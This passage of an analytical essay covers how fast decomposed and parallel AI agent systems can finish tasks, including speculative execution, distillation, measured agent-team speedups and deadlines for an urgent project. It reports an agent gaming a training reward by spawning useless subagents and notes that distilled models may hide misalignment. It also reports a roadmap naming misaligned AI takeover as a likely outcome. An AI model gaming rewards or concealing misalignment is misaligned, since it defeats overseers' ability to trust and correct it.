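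When the results arrive, the system compares the first step's answer with the guess that the second step used as input. If they match, the second step's result is valid, and the system compares it with the next guess. At the first mismatch, the system throws away all later results and starts a new round from the last valid one.

Every round completes at least one step. If each guess is right with probability α, independently of the others, the second result stands with probability α, the third with probability α², and so on. The expected number of steps completed per round is therefore

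1 + α + α² + … + αᵏ = (1 − αᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − α)

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) derives this formula for tokens, but the same argument works for subtasks. With α at 0.8 and k at 4, a round completes 3.4 steps on average. Increasing k to 10 raises the average only to 4.6, and no value of k can raise it above 1/(1 − α), which is 5.

Guessing also takes time. If each guess takes a tenth as long as a step, and the guesses have to be made in order, the greatest speedup at this accuracy is about 2.5 times, which comes from running six steps ahead. Guessing was faster for Leviathan and colleagues, whose small models took less than 5% as long per token as the large ones. They made an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times faster without changing its output.

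Trees benefit less than single chains from guessing ahead because a parent waits for its slowest branch. Suppose ten subtasks run at once, each a chain of two ten-minute leaves. The system starts each second leaf early by guessing the first leaf's answer, and 80% of its guesses are right. Each chain then takes 12 minutes on average instead of 20. But the chance that all ten guesses are right is only 11%, so the parent still waits 18.9 minutes on average.

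A correct guess higher in the tree saves far more time. In the example tree with chains of two, guessing the answer of the first subtree in the top-level chain would cut the span from 17 hours to 8.5. However, the guesser would have to predict the result of 100,000 leaves that together do two years of work.

### Several guesses for each step

A system with plenty of machines can try several guesses for each step. If each of m guesses has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. In the example with ten chains, three guesses at 80% each would raise the chance of success to 99.2% for one chain and 92% for all ten.

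The amount of work rises quickly when the system also runs several steps ahead, because each guess about one step needs its own set of guesses about the next. The table is for a system that runs four steps ahead, where each guess has a 50% chance of being right.

| Guesses per step | Accuracy (α) | Steps completed per round | Steps run per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.9 | 5 |
| 2 | 75% | 3.1 | 31 |
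| 3 | 87.5% | 3.9 | 121 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 4.7 | 781 |

Running ten steps ahead with three guesses at each step would take 88,573 runs per round. The independence assumption is also optimistic, since a model's third guess is usually worse than its first.

A better system would use its machines for the most likely sequences instead of every combination. *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light* (Pankratov and Alistarh, 2025) derives a limit on how much this can achieve for tokens. It assumes that guessing takes no time, that the guesser knows the exact probability of every sequence, and that these probabilities follow the same pattern at every step. Even under these assumptions, the expected number of tokens accepted per round grows at most logarithmically with the number that the large model can check at once. Each doubling of capacity therefore adds at most a roughly fixed number of tokens, and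 that number is smaller when the model's output is harder to predict.

### Speculation by AI agents

Measured gains for AI agents are well below these limits. In *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025), two copies of GPT-5 played chess. While one player thought about its move, a faster setting of the same model guessed three possible moves, and the other player began working out a reply to each. At least one guess was right 54.7% of the time, but the games took only 19.5% less time. The formula for one step ahead gives a 35% saving if guessing is instantaneous. In practice, guessing took time, and some correct guesses led to positions so simple that the reply needed little thought anyway.

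Looking further ahead brought modest time savings. *Dynamic Speculative Agent Planning* (Guan, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used a cheap agent to propose the next steps of a plan and a stronger one to check them. Looking two steps ahead typically took 15% to 25% less time than planning one step at a time. Looking six steps ahead took 3% to 19% less time than looking two ahead, but cost 1.6 to 2.9 times as much.

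Working ahead is limited mainly because long runs of correct guesses are rare. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of what agents would do next on computer tasks. A single predicted action was right 20.9% of the time, three in a row 2.4% and five in a row 1.2%. If the guesses were independent, three in a row would be right only 0.9% of the time and five in a row 0.04%, so agents' actions are evidently more predictable in some stretches than in others, but a 1.2% success rate is still too low to be much use.

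The AOSpec system tries to predict one slow tool call several steps early instead of guessing the whole chain. Calls to tools that took at least a second were 17% of all calls but accounted for 97% of the time spent on tools. AOSpec runs the predicted call in a copy of the agent's environment, so the result is ready if the agent later makes exactly that call and nothing relevant has changed. It also guesses what a running tool will return so that the agent can continue thinking. In calculations based on recorded runs, AOSpec saved 11.8% of the time with a model writing 50 tokens per second, and 32.5% at 1,000 tokens per second, where tools account for more of the total.

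Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, ran a similar system live on programming tasks. One small model guesses the agent's next command, and another guesses that command's output so that the first can guess the command after it. Each guessed command runs on a private copy of the files. The system keeps a result only if the main agent asks for the same command and every file the command read is still current. Agents finished two sets of tasks 1.31 and 1.35 times faster, and progressed 1.27 times faster on a third set of much longer tasks. No chain of guesses supplied more than four usable steps.

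More machines would not have helped much. Yu and colleagues estimate that with unlimited copies of the environment, the three speedups would have been 1.54, 1.67 and 1.32. The main agent still has to write every command itself, so only the time spent waiting for tools can shrink. *SPORK* (2026) puts that time at 16% to 37% of the total on three other sets of agent tasks. By Amdahl's law, eliminating it would make those agents 1.2 to 1.6 times faster.

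Most of these systems accept only exact matches, which suits short commands better than the paragraphs that subtasks often return. Accepting close guesses requires a way to judge closeness, and Ro and colleagues tried measures such as the number of words two answers share. The best one was fairly good at recognising equivalent answers in instruction-following and tool-use tasks, but no measure did better than chance on code and mathematics. Changing a single character can break a program, and two correct programs may look completely different.

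### Actions that cannot be guessed

A wrong guess is harmless only if the system can discard everything that followed from it. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, allows a step to run on a guess if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It has no outside effects, like looking something up or drafting text.
- Repeating it with the right input overwrites the wrong result, like saving a record under a fixed name.
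- The system can hold back its effect until the guess is confirmed, like a message waiting in an outbox.

Immediately sending an email, charging a card or switching on a machine meets none of these conditions. Fareed rules out such steps even when the guess is very likely to be right, because counting only the wasted computation leaves out the harm a wrong guess would do. Ye and colleagues are less strict and would let a system repair some mistakes afterwards, for example with a refund. That would be risky in a pivotal act, because a later repair can't undo what a rival learned from the first attempt.

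These rules still allow a lot of early work. A system can write the instructions for an irreversible step, test them in a simulation and have them ready to send. But the step has to wait for its true input. Work that depends on the step's outcome also has to wait, unless the system can guess that outcome.

### Racing complete plans

A system can also run several complete plans at once and use the result of whichever finishes first. This is like sending the same request to two machines, except that the plans may take quite different approaches.

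*Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with M1-Parallel, which gives the same question to several teams of agents and stops them all when one answers. For a question about the birthplaces of American presidents, one team scrolled through a long Wikipedia page, while another found a site listing the birthplaces and wrote a short program to look up their coordinates.

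On 165 questions that needed web searches, files and calculations, three teams were 1.6 to 1.8 times faster than one and cost 1.7 to 1.8 times as much. Five teams were 1.8 to 2.2 times faster and cost 2.2 to 2.6 times as much. The cost rose less than the number of teams because the losing teams stopped early.

These results fit a simple model in which 38% of a team's average time is fixed and the rest is exponentially distributed. The model gives a speedup of 1.7 with three teams and 2.0 with five. If it is right, the speedup over one team could never exceed 2.6, however many teams were used.

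The first team to finish may have given up too soon. On the question about presidents, one team stopped early and gave a wrong answer. Taking the first answer did not reduce the number of questions solved overall. On a very important task, though, somebody should check that answer before stopping the other teams. Waiting for all three teams and having a model weigh their answers solved about nine more questions, but it usually took longer than using one team.

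Trying different ways of splitting the task in parallel and taking the first answer could save much more time than running copies of the same deep tree. Copies would save little because fast and slow steps partly cancel out over a long chain. Suppose a planner usually produces the example tree with chains of three, which takes 6.6 days, but one time in ten produces a tree with chains of two, which takes 17 hours. Twenty independent attempts running at once would have an 88% chance of producing an answer within 17 hours, and would cost about $1.1 million at the earlier estimate of $56,000 per tree.

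But Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model to make each new plan different from the previous ones worked no better than simply asking for a plan several times. They suspect the model added unnecessary steps just to be different.

### Training a model to replace the tree

Iterated amplification, the training method that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, can do much of a tree's serial work in advance. It relies on distillation, which means training a model to imitate a slower system's answers.

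In the first round, the system splits each training question in two, has copies of the current model answer the halves, and combines the results. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, so that one call replaces a tree of three nodes. In the next round, copies of the improved model answer the halves, and training teaches the model to imitate a tree of seven nodes. Each round adds a level, so after 99 rounds the model would imitate a binary tree with 99 levels of splitting and about 10³⁰ nodes. A billion machines would need more than a million billion years to work through that tree at 40 seconds per node, but the trained model could answer in one call.

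The rounds must run in order, because each needs the model from the previous one. More machines can shorten a round by producing training examples faster, but they cannot run round 50 before round 49. At one day per round, 99 rounds take just over three months, and at one week per round they take almost two years. If imperfect imitation required a hundred times as many rounds, they would take 27 years even at one day each. Distillation therefore helps with an urgent act only if training starts long before the window opens. The training also has to cover the right kind of question, since the exact question may be unknown in advance.

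Errors can build up from round to round. Suppose the model starts out 99% accurate, each round introduces a fresh error in 1% of answers, and a combined answer is right only if both halves are. After six rounds, the model is right 28% of the time, and after nine, almost never. If the parent catches every mistake in the halves, the error rate stays at 1%. Real systems would fall in between, so developers would need reliable checks between rounds, which add to the training time.

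Training also may not let a model compress the tree into a short answer. If the problem is inherently serial, the model still has to write out the steps as a long chain of thought. Distillation works best where there is a pattern to learn, much as an experienced doctor can recognise a disease without working through every textbook step.

The finished model also lacks much of what made the tree attractive for safety. It returns an answer without the sub-answers that people could have checked. A debate could recover some of them by having the model defend its answer one level at a time, but with two 40-second messages per level, 99 levels would take over two hours. The reasons the model gives may also not be the ones that produced the answer. And because the model has learned the abilities of the whole tree, it is no longer one of the weak components that Ought considered less likely to hide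 misalignment.

A compromise is to distil only the lowest levels. Suppose developers train a model to answer the bottom three levels of the example tree directly, in the ten minutes that a leaf takes. The span falls from 17 hours to about two with chains of two, and from 6.6 days to 5.8 hours with chains of three. People can still inspect the upper three levels, but they can no longer check the million original leaves. They can, however, compare a sample of the model's answers with those from the full subtrees before they are under time pressure.

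### Stored results and advance preparation

The simplest way to save time is to store answers that may be needed again. In Vaniver's example, separate branches of a tree prove the same lemma thousands of times. Storing the first proof would avoid most of that work, but it shortens the critical path only if the proof is finished before a step on that path needs it.

Stored results help most with repetitive work. In Chen, Guo and colleagues' tests, a system that reused earlier tool outputs cut median task time by only 3%, but the 99th percentile by 35%. Records of past work can also improve guesses. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate with Memory*, gave a guessing model access to earlier runs, including its own mistakes. On simulated household chores, its accuracy rose from 16% to 40%. The estimated time saved grew from about 28% to more than 50% as the records accumulated. On web browsing,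 where tasks vary more, accuracy rose only from about 20% to 24%. A one-time task has no past runs to learn from, although many of its subtasks may be routine.

*Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and Beerel, 2026) describes a system that stores sequences of actions that often occur together. A small model runs ahead of the main one. If its actions match a stored sequence and the main model confirms the first action, the system accepts the rest without checking them with the main model. On customer-service tasks, this doubled the time saved by ordinary speculation, from 9.3% to 18.6%, with no loss of accuracy. On a harder set of tasks involving everyday apps, it raised the time saved from 40.4% to 44.9%, but the agents completed 68 of 168 tasks instead of 70. The extra speed comes from skipping the main model's decision on later steps in the sequence, so the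 method is a poor choice when those decisions also serve as safety checks.

People who expect an urgent task can also do parts of it beforehand. If the first subtree in the example tree's top-level chain doesn't depend on future events, they can finish it early and halve the 17-hour span. They should record which facts each result relied on, as Yu and colleagues' system does with files, so they can find and redo any results that go out of date.

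Preparing for events that are still uncertain is much more expensive. Running the example tree for every combination of ten yes-or-no uncertainties would cost about $57 million, and for twenty it would cost about $59 billion. Planners can reduce the cost by reusing every result that is the same across many combinations, but they still have to think of the right uncertainties in advance.

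## What parallel agent systems have achieved

The large speedups in the earlier tables are calculated. Measured speedups for real teams of AI agents on whole tasks are mostly between 1x and 5x, and some teams take longer than a single agent. Much larger teams have proved theorems and written entire programs within days or weeks, but nobody has measured how long those jobs would have taken with fewer agents.

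### A controlled test of Amdahl's law

For *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues gave three programming jobs to teams of one to five agents. The jobs were to write a library of mathematical functions, analyse simulated data and draw a picture in code. All the agents in a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each job had twenty subtasks and came in three versions:

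- In the highly parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent of one another.
- In the mixed version, ten subtasks formed a chain and the other ten were independent.
- In the highly serial version, 16 subtasks depended on one another.

With five agents, Amdahl's law allows speedups of 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 on these versions.

In the first experiment, the researchers decided beforehand which agent would do each subtask. The highly parallel jobs sped up most and the serial ones hardly at all, as Amdahl's law predicts. But the typical speedup on the highly parallel jobs was only 2.2, and all teams except the Claude teams were clearly below the law's limit. The median speedup across all three versions was 1.36.

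The teams fell further short than this comparison suggests, because Amdahl's formula assumes that no other work happens during the serial part. In the mixed version, one agent could work through the chain while another did the ten independent subtasks. If all the subtasks took equally long, two agents would finish in half the time, a speedup of 2, but the formula gives a maximum of only 1.33.

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and discussed the choice with each other. The median speedup was 0.88, so a typical team took about 14% longer than one agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, rewrote files a teammate had finished, and started subtasks before anyone had done the work they depended on. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. In some rounds, agents exchanged messages without completing anything. Larger teams used more tokens but were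 no faster.

Self-organised teams lost less time to stragglers, because an agent that finished early could pick up another subtask. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how much longer the slowest agent took than the average agent in each round. The median gap was 1.42 seconds in self-organised teams and 2.64 seconds in teams with fixed assignments. With fixed assignments, the median gap was 3.91 seconds on mixed jobs and 1.73 seconds on highly parallel ones. Saving about a second per round evidently did not make up for the time that self-organised teams lost to conflicts.

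On highly serial jobs with fixed assignments, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished 1.13 times as fast. The speedup could not have exceeded 1.25 with any number of agents, so the teams got about half of the possible gain.

These jobs were easier to divide than most real ones, because the researchers had written down every dependency in advance. Agents on an unfamiliar job would have to discover the dependencies as they went.

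### Training a model to shorten the critical path

None of those models had special training for the experiment. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its model Kimi K2.5 specifically to divide work. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a main agent that splits a task and starts subagents to do the pieces. Only the main agent learns during this training. If the subagents also learned, the developers could not tell whether a bad result came from a poor division of the task or from poor work on one piece.

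The developers needed a measure of time that would reward useful parallel work, so they defined critical steps. The main agent works in stages, numbered from 1 to T. In each stage it either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents and waits for all of them. Write S_main(t) for the number of steps the main agent takes in stage t, which is usually one, and S_sub,i(t) for the number taken by subagent i. Then

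critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

where the sum runs over all T stages. Suppose the main agent takes one step to start ten subagents, nine of which take eight steps each while the tenth takes 20. The total is 93 steps, but only 21 are critical. Ten more subagents with short subtasks would increase the total and leave the critical steps at 21. Dividing the longest subtask between two subagents that take ten steps each would cut them to 11.

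In training, the developers limited critical steps instead of total steps. A main agent that did everything itself would often run out of steps before it finished. Starting needless subagents would not help, because subagents save critical steps only when they shorten the longest branch.

Even with that limit, the main agent tended to work alone early in training, which the developers call serial collapse, so they added a reward for starting subagents. The agent could then cheat by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do. To discourage this, the developers added another reward for subtasks that subagents completed. They gradually reduced both rewards to zero, so that by the end only the quality of the result counted.

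Critical steps are a rough guide to time, because a step that writes 5,000 tokens counts the same as one that writes 50. The measure also assumes that the main agent waits for a whole group of subagents to finish before continuing. Suppose one subagent takes 20 steps and another takes five, and the faster one's answer leads to another subtask of 20 steps. The formula gives 42 critical steps. If the main agent could start the new subtask as soon as the faster subagent finished, the longest chain would be 27 steps.

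The developers tested the system on WideSearch, a benchmark that requires an agent to collect many pieces of information from many sources. The group of agents reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and the speedup was greatest at the highest target score. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to over 7 times a reference level, while the group's grew from 0.6 to 1.6 times that level. A higher target mostly means more items to look up, and subagents can look them up at the same time. The group's time still more than doubled, so the higher targets lengthened its critical path too.

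In announcing the model, Kimi describes the same 3- to 4.5-fold saving as a reduction in critical steps, which cut wall-clock time by "up to 4.5×". The typical time saving may therefore have been smaller. The main agent can start up to 100 subagents, so even a 4.5-fold saving is far less than perfect division of the work among them would give.

Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *TAMAS*, trained a system called LAMaS to arrange small teams of agents that answer mathematics, programming and general knowledge questions. Training penalizes slowness, and each call to a model receives a share of the penalty equal to the length of the longest path through that call divided by the length of the critical path. A call that finishes long before its answer is needed therefore receives a small share. LAMaS answered 56% to 76% sooner than the most accurate of three competing systems and was at least as accurate.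 Without the penalty, accuracy barely changed, but answers took 24% to 70% longer. A single call to a model was faster than LAMaS but less accurate. On school mathematics, it took 5.4 seconds and was right 87% of the time, while LAMaS took 11.7 seconds and was right 94% of the time.

### When extra agents make things worse

SquidAgent, the system that weighs the time saved by parallel work against the overhead, finished nine programming and writing tasks 2.6 times faster on average than a single agent. On four of these tasks, it produced 32% fewer words per second when Lin and colleagues made it run every eligible group of subtasks in parallel. One of the four was a mathematics reference book with six chapters and four appendices. Agents could write the chapters at the same time, but the appendices referred to one another. The system produced 45 to 51 words per second when it wrote the appendices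 in order, compared with 34 to 41 when different agents wrote them simultaneously.

SquidAgent has to predict which arrangement will be faster, but models were very poor at predicting how long they would take. Their estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with the actual times, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relationship. Their estimates of how many tokens they would write were much better, at 0.77, so the system uses the token estimates. These help only if writing takes up most of the time. A plan with slow tests or physical work would need another way to estimate its critical path.

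Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured scores, not times. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task, each with the same computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents could examine different parts of a question separately, a team with a co-ordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On web browsing, agents that talked to one another directly scored 9% higher. On a planning game in which each move limits the later ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

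Part of that loss came from the fixed budget, since tokens that agents spent on messages were not available for planning. Unlimited computing power would remove that problem, but agents would still have to condense what they know into messages to each other, and Kim and colleagues argue that this always loses information. Once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding others tended to lower the score. Single agents have become much more capable since then, so teams may now improve quality less on tasks of this kind, even where they save time.

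Using fewer agents sometimes makes a system faster. In *El Agente Gráfico*, Bai, Aldossary and colleagues (2026) replaced their own team of chemistry agents with one agent that calls prepared workflows. With the same main model and the same university exercises, the average time fell from 1,827 seconds to 404, and the number of model requests fell from 168 to 9. The new design also changed other things, so the comparison can't separate the effect of each change. But when ordinary software can run a workflow, agents don't need to discuss what to do next, and every such discussion on the critical path delays the answer.

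### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI ran a far larger team of AI agents on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, even when any outside force acting on the fluid is smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem produced about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and to verify it.

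The 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, an average of 13 million tokens each, or 41 per second. That is close to the speed at which leading models write a single answer, so the agents seem to have spent most of the time writing instead of waiting. They sent about 270 messages each, or one every 20 minutes.

These averages are rough. OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to separate groups, including versions that asked for a proof of the opposite result. The 10,000 agents belonged to the successful group, but the token count seems to cover the other groups as well, in which case each agent wrote less than 13 million tokens. On the other hand, OpenAI moved many agents over from other problems partway through the 88 hours, and those agents must have written faster than the average suggests. OpenAI also switched to a newer version of its model during the run, which may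 have had a different speed.

At 41 tokens per second, one agent would have needed about 100 years to write as much as the whole team. The team was not necessarily 10,000 times faster, because many of those tokens went on approaches that failed or on work that several agents did at once. A single agent might have tried a better approach early and stopped when it succeeded, or it might never have found the proof.

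#### What verification adds

Amdahl's reasoning gives a limit for the whole job. The search and the verification took 105 hours together. If the verification always took 17 hours and could not begin until the search had finished, speeding up the search would have the following effect:

| Search made faster by | Time for search | Time for whole job | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the actual run) | 88 hours | 105 hours | 1 |
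| 2 | 44 hours | 61 hours | 1.7 |
| 10 | 8.8 hours | 25.8 hours | 4.1 |
| 100 | 53 minutes | 17.9 hours | 5.9 |
| no limit | 0 | 17 hours | 6.2 |

OpenAI could not have made the whole job more than 6.2 times faster by adding agents to the search. This limit assumes that the 17 hours stay fixed, which they might not. Different agents could translate separate lemmas at the same time, or start on lemmas already settled before the search ends. People could also use the proof while the check runs in the background.

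#### What the Euler proof adds

The search had at least two parts in sequence. First, nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the remaining problems, moved agents to it and gave them the Euler solution to work from.

If the 88 hours began when the whole effort did, the Euler solution cannot have arrived before about hour 50, and the large group would have had at most 38 hours to use it. If the solution was also essential, it was on the critical path, and extra agents on Navier–Stokes could not have brought the whole job below 67 hours (50 for Euler and 17 for verification). Adding them would then have sped up the job by a factor of at most 1.6, not 6.2. However, the agents might well have found another route without the Euler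 solution.

The two runs cannot show how much the extra agents helped. The Navier–Stokes run had about 100 times as many agents and took nearly twice as long, but it worked on a different problem, gave its agents a head start, and partly used a newer model. A fair test would give the same problem to groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. OpenAI did not publish such a comparison or the run's critical path. At 41 tokens per second, the longest chain that fits into 88 hours is about 13 million tokens, or 6,500 nodes of 2,000 tokens each, but the real chain could have been far shorter.

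After some time, OpenAI also used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from every group, and passed them on in new prompts. The successful group received such help. These exchanges can save a lot of duplicated work, but an agent that needs another group's idea must wait for it to be thought of, written down and passed on.

#### The work that came before

The critical path of the discovery as a whole began years before the first agent started. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Martínez-Zoroa introduced the main techniques in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, and by 2023 the two had used them to prove a weaker result about the Euler equations. The remaining step was to make the outside force smooth. OpenAI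 started its run after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of the famous open problems, which may have made the attempt look more worthwhile.

An OpenAI researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine estimated that the computing cost several million dollars. A government or large company would spend much more than that on an emergency. This suggests that an urgent project is more likely to lack preparation than money, at least if its final stage resembles this one.

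### Large programming projects

In early 2026, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux operating system. No agent was in charge. Each agent picked a task, recorded its choice in a shared folder so that the others wouldn't take it, and merged its changes with theirs when it finished.

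Running agents in parallel worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could work on a different one. Later, each agent could take a different small program that would not compile. Then the agents tried to compile the kernel, the core of Linux, which is one very large program. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so running 16 agents was no better than running one.

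Carlini solved the problem with GCC, an established compiler that handled the kernel correctly. A test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel failed to run, the fault lay in that selection, and further tests could narrow it down. Each agent tested a different selection, so the agents found different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took extra tests.

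The job had looked serial because each bug hid the ones behind it. GCC removed that dependency by supplying a correct version of everything an agent was not working on, much as the known positions of the disks would let MAKER work on many moves of the puzzle at once. This method requires an existing program that already does the whole job. On a new task, without such a reference, the agents might have had to fix one bug at a time.

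The agents produced 140 million tokens in two weeks. Each agent averaged about seven per second, or 8.75 million in total. If they generated 50 tokens per second, each agent would have spent about a seventh of the time writing. The rest presumably went on running tests, reading files and pausing between sessions. Carlini noticed that agents would spend hours running tests if nothing stopped them, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests.

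Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, ran larger teams at about the same time. Its agents first co-ordinated through a shared file, which each had to lock before changing. Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, so twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had altered the file since it was read. Agents no longer had to wait for the lock, but they began to avoid difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead.

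The arrangement that worked best was closer to a task tree. Planners studied the program, created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. Each worker did one task without talking to the others. At the end of every cycle, another agent decided whether to continue. Cursor also tried an agent that checked and combined everyone's work, but removed it because it delayed work more than it helped. Hundreds of workers running at once then wrote a web browser with over a million lines of code in close to a week. Cursor never meant outsiders to use the browser, and *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's later post, says the company expected the code to have flaws.

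Some delays remained. Planners did not start the next step as soon as their tasks were complete, and some agents ran for far too long. In another project, agents took more than three weeks to move Cursor's own program from one software framework to another, and people still had to review the result carefully.

Cursor's browser project made about 1,000 commits an hour, and its next system reached 1,000 a second, according to The Decoder. Ordinary version-control software could not keep up, so Cursor built its own. This roughly 3,600-fold increase in throughput doesn't show how much sooner a particular program was ready, because agents can make many commits while undoing one another's work, as Cursor's earlier agents did.

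Neither company timed a single agent on the same project, so the speedup is unknown. Cursor's system is the closest of these to a deep task tree, because its planners can start other planners. Kimi K2.5's main agent hands tasks directly to subagents, so its nesting depth is one. These measurements therefore include neither the long spans calculated for six levels of chains nor the speedups in the thousands.

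### Which kinds of task sped up

The tasks that gained most could be divided into pieces that agents could finish and check without seeing one another's work, such as looking up facts about hundreds of items or repairing hundreds of unrelated faults. The results of these tasks were also easy to combine. Lists of facts need little more than joining, whereas four appendices that cite one another must all use the same names and numbers.

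Teams of agents that did not speed up were held back by different problems, some easier to solve than others. In Cursor's first system, agents had to take turns changing a shared file. A better way of handing out tasks removed this obstacle without changing the tasks themselves. The agents working on the Linux kernel were held back because nobody had found a way to give them separate bugs. Both projects appeared to have reached the limit of parallel work when they had not.

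In the planning game and the chains of programming subtasks, by contrast, later steps needed the results of earlier ones. Better organisation could save the time that agents wasted, but it could not make a serial job much faster when the maximum speedup was 1.25. To exceed that limit, a designer would have to change the job itself, for example by fixing in advance what one step passes to the next.

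A slow team is therefore weak evidence that a task has a long critical path. To find the cause of the delay, a designer could record when each agent was working, when it was waiting, and what it was waiting for. There is probably time to save if agents mostly queue for a file or repeat one another's work, but more agents will not help if they are waiting for an answer that another agent is still working out. LAMaS produces this kind of record, including the critical path, for each question it answers.

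Designers can also use results from similar tasks to choose a design. Kim and colleagues built a model that uses measurable features of a task and a team to predict which design will score best, and it was right in 87% of held-out cases. It was much worse at predicting the scores themselves, explaining only about 37% of the variation. A one-time task may not resemble any task in the records, which would make this approach harder to apply.

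Searching for a rare idea is a special case, because agents can help without dividing the task. If the time one agent needs to find the idea is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10,000 hours, then 10,000 agents searching independently would find it in one hour on average. M1-Parallel gained far less from racing its teams, probably because part of the time each team needed was the same for all of them.

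Part of the Navier–Stokes run may have worked this way, since OpenAI encouraged its groups to try different approaches. But once an agent has the idea, it still has to work out the proof, and most of the other agents can no longer save time by looking for something else. If finding the idea takes 10,000 agent-hours, split evenly among the agents, and working it out takes another 20 hours in sequence, 100 agents would need 120 hours, 10,000 would need 21 and a million would need just over 20.

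## Whether a decomposed system can meet an urgent deadline

Whether a tree that takes hours or weeks is fast enough depends on the deadline its users face. They may have to finish before a certain date, or before a rival with a faster system.

### Two tests

The absolute test compares the tree with the window. Write T_plan for the time spent working out what to do, T_act for the time spent doing it, and W for the window, counted from the moment work starts. The tree passes if

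T_plan + T_act ≤ W

The relative test compares the tree with a rival who uses a single, undivided system for the same job. If the rival needs a time T_rival in total and starts H later, the tree passes if

T_plan + T_act ≤ T_rival + H

Suppose the window is 90 days, the tree needs 17 hours and the rival's system needs one hour. The tree passes the absolute test. But if the rival starts ten hours after the tree, it still finishes six hours earlier, so the tree fails the relative test.

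Suppose the job also includes construction that takes both sides 100 days. With a one-day head start, the tree beats the rival and passes the relative test, but both miss the 90-day window.

With construction time included, the tree is less than 1% slower than the rival instead of 17 times slower, but it still needs a 16-hour head start. If the rival can respond to what the tree does, the tree may have to produce a new answer each time. Ten exchanges would put it 160 hours behind, or almost a week.

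### How long the window might be

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that the time available is short because chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. He expects five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first group gaining that ability. He argues that if the most powerful groups all hold back, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stops everywhere. Elsewhere he writes of another group causing the disaster six months, a year or three years later. He offers these figures as illustrations and does not derive them.

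Many of the calculated spans would fit within an urgent deadline. A nine-level version of the example tree with chains of three has a billion leaves and a span of 178 days, so it could finish within six months on enough machines.

Safety researchers now also plan for shorter windows. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) summarises a plan, co-written by Ryan Greenblatt, for a responsible company that leads its competitors by one to twelve months. The company keeps improving its AIs until they could take over AI development and safety research. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough to do that work. It has to keep some of the lead because the AIs will also need time to work safely.

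A company with a six-month lead might therefore pause for four months. Four months is 18 times the span of the example tree with chains of three (6.6 days), but the tree with chains of five would miss the deadline by about five days. The roadmap does not claim that the time will be enough, and it describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the plan's most likely outcome.

Measured gaps between developers fall within the same range. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of leading Chinese open-weight models at four to seven months, down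 from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

The gap may have started to widen since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the gap could reach nine months, as the United States restricts access to chips and American companies make it harder to train on their models' output. The estimate also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

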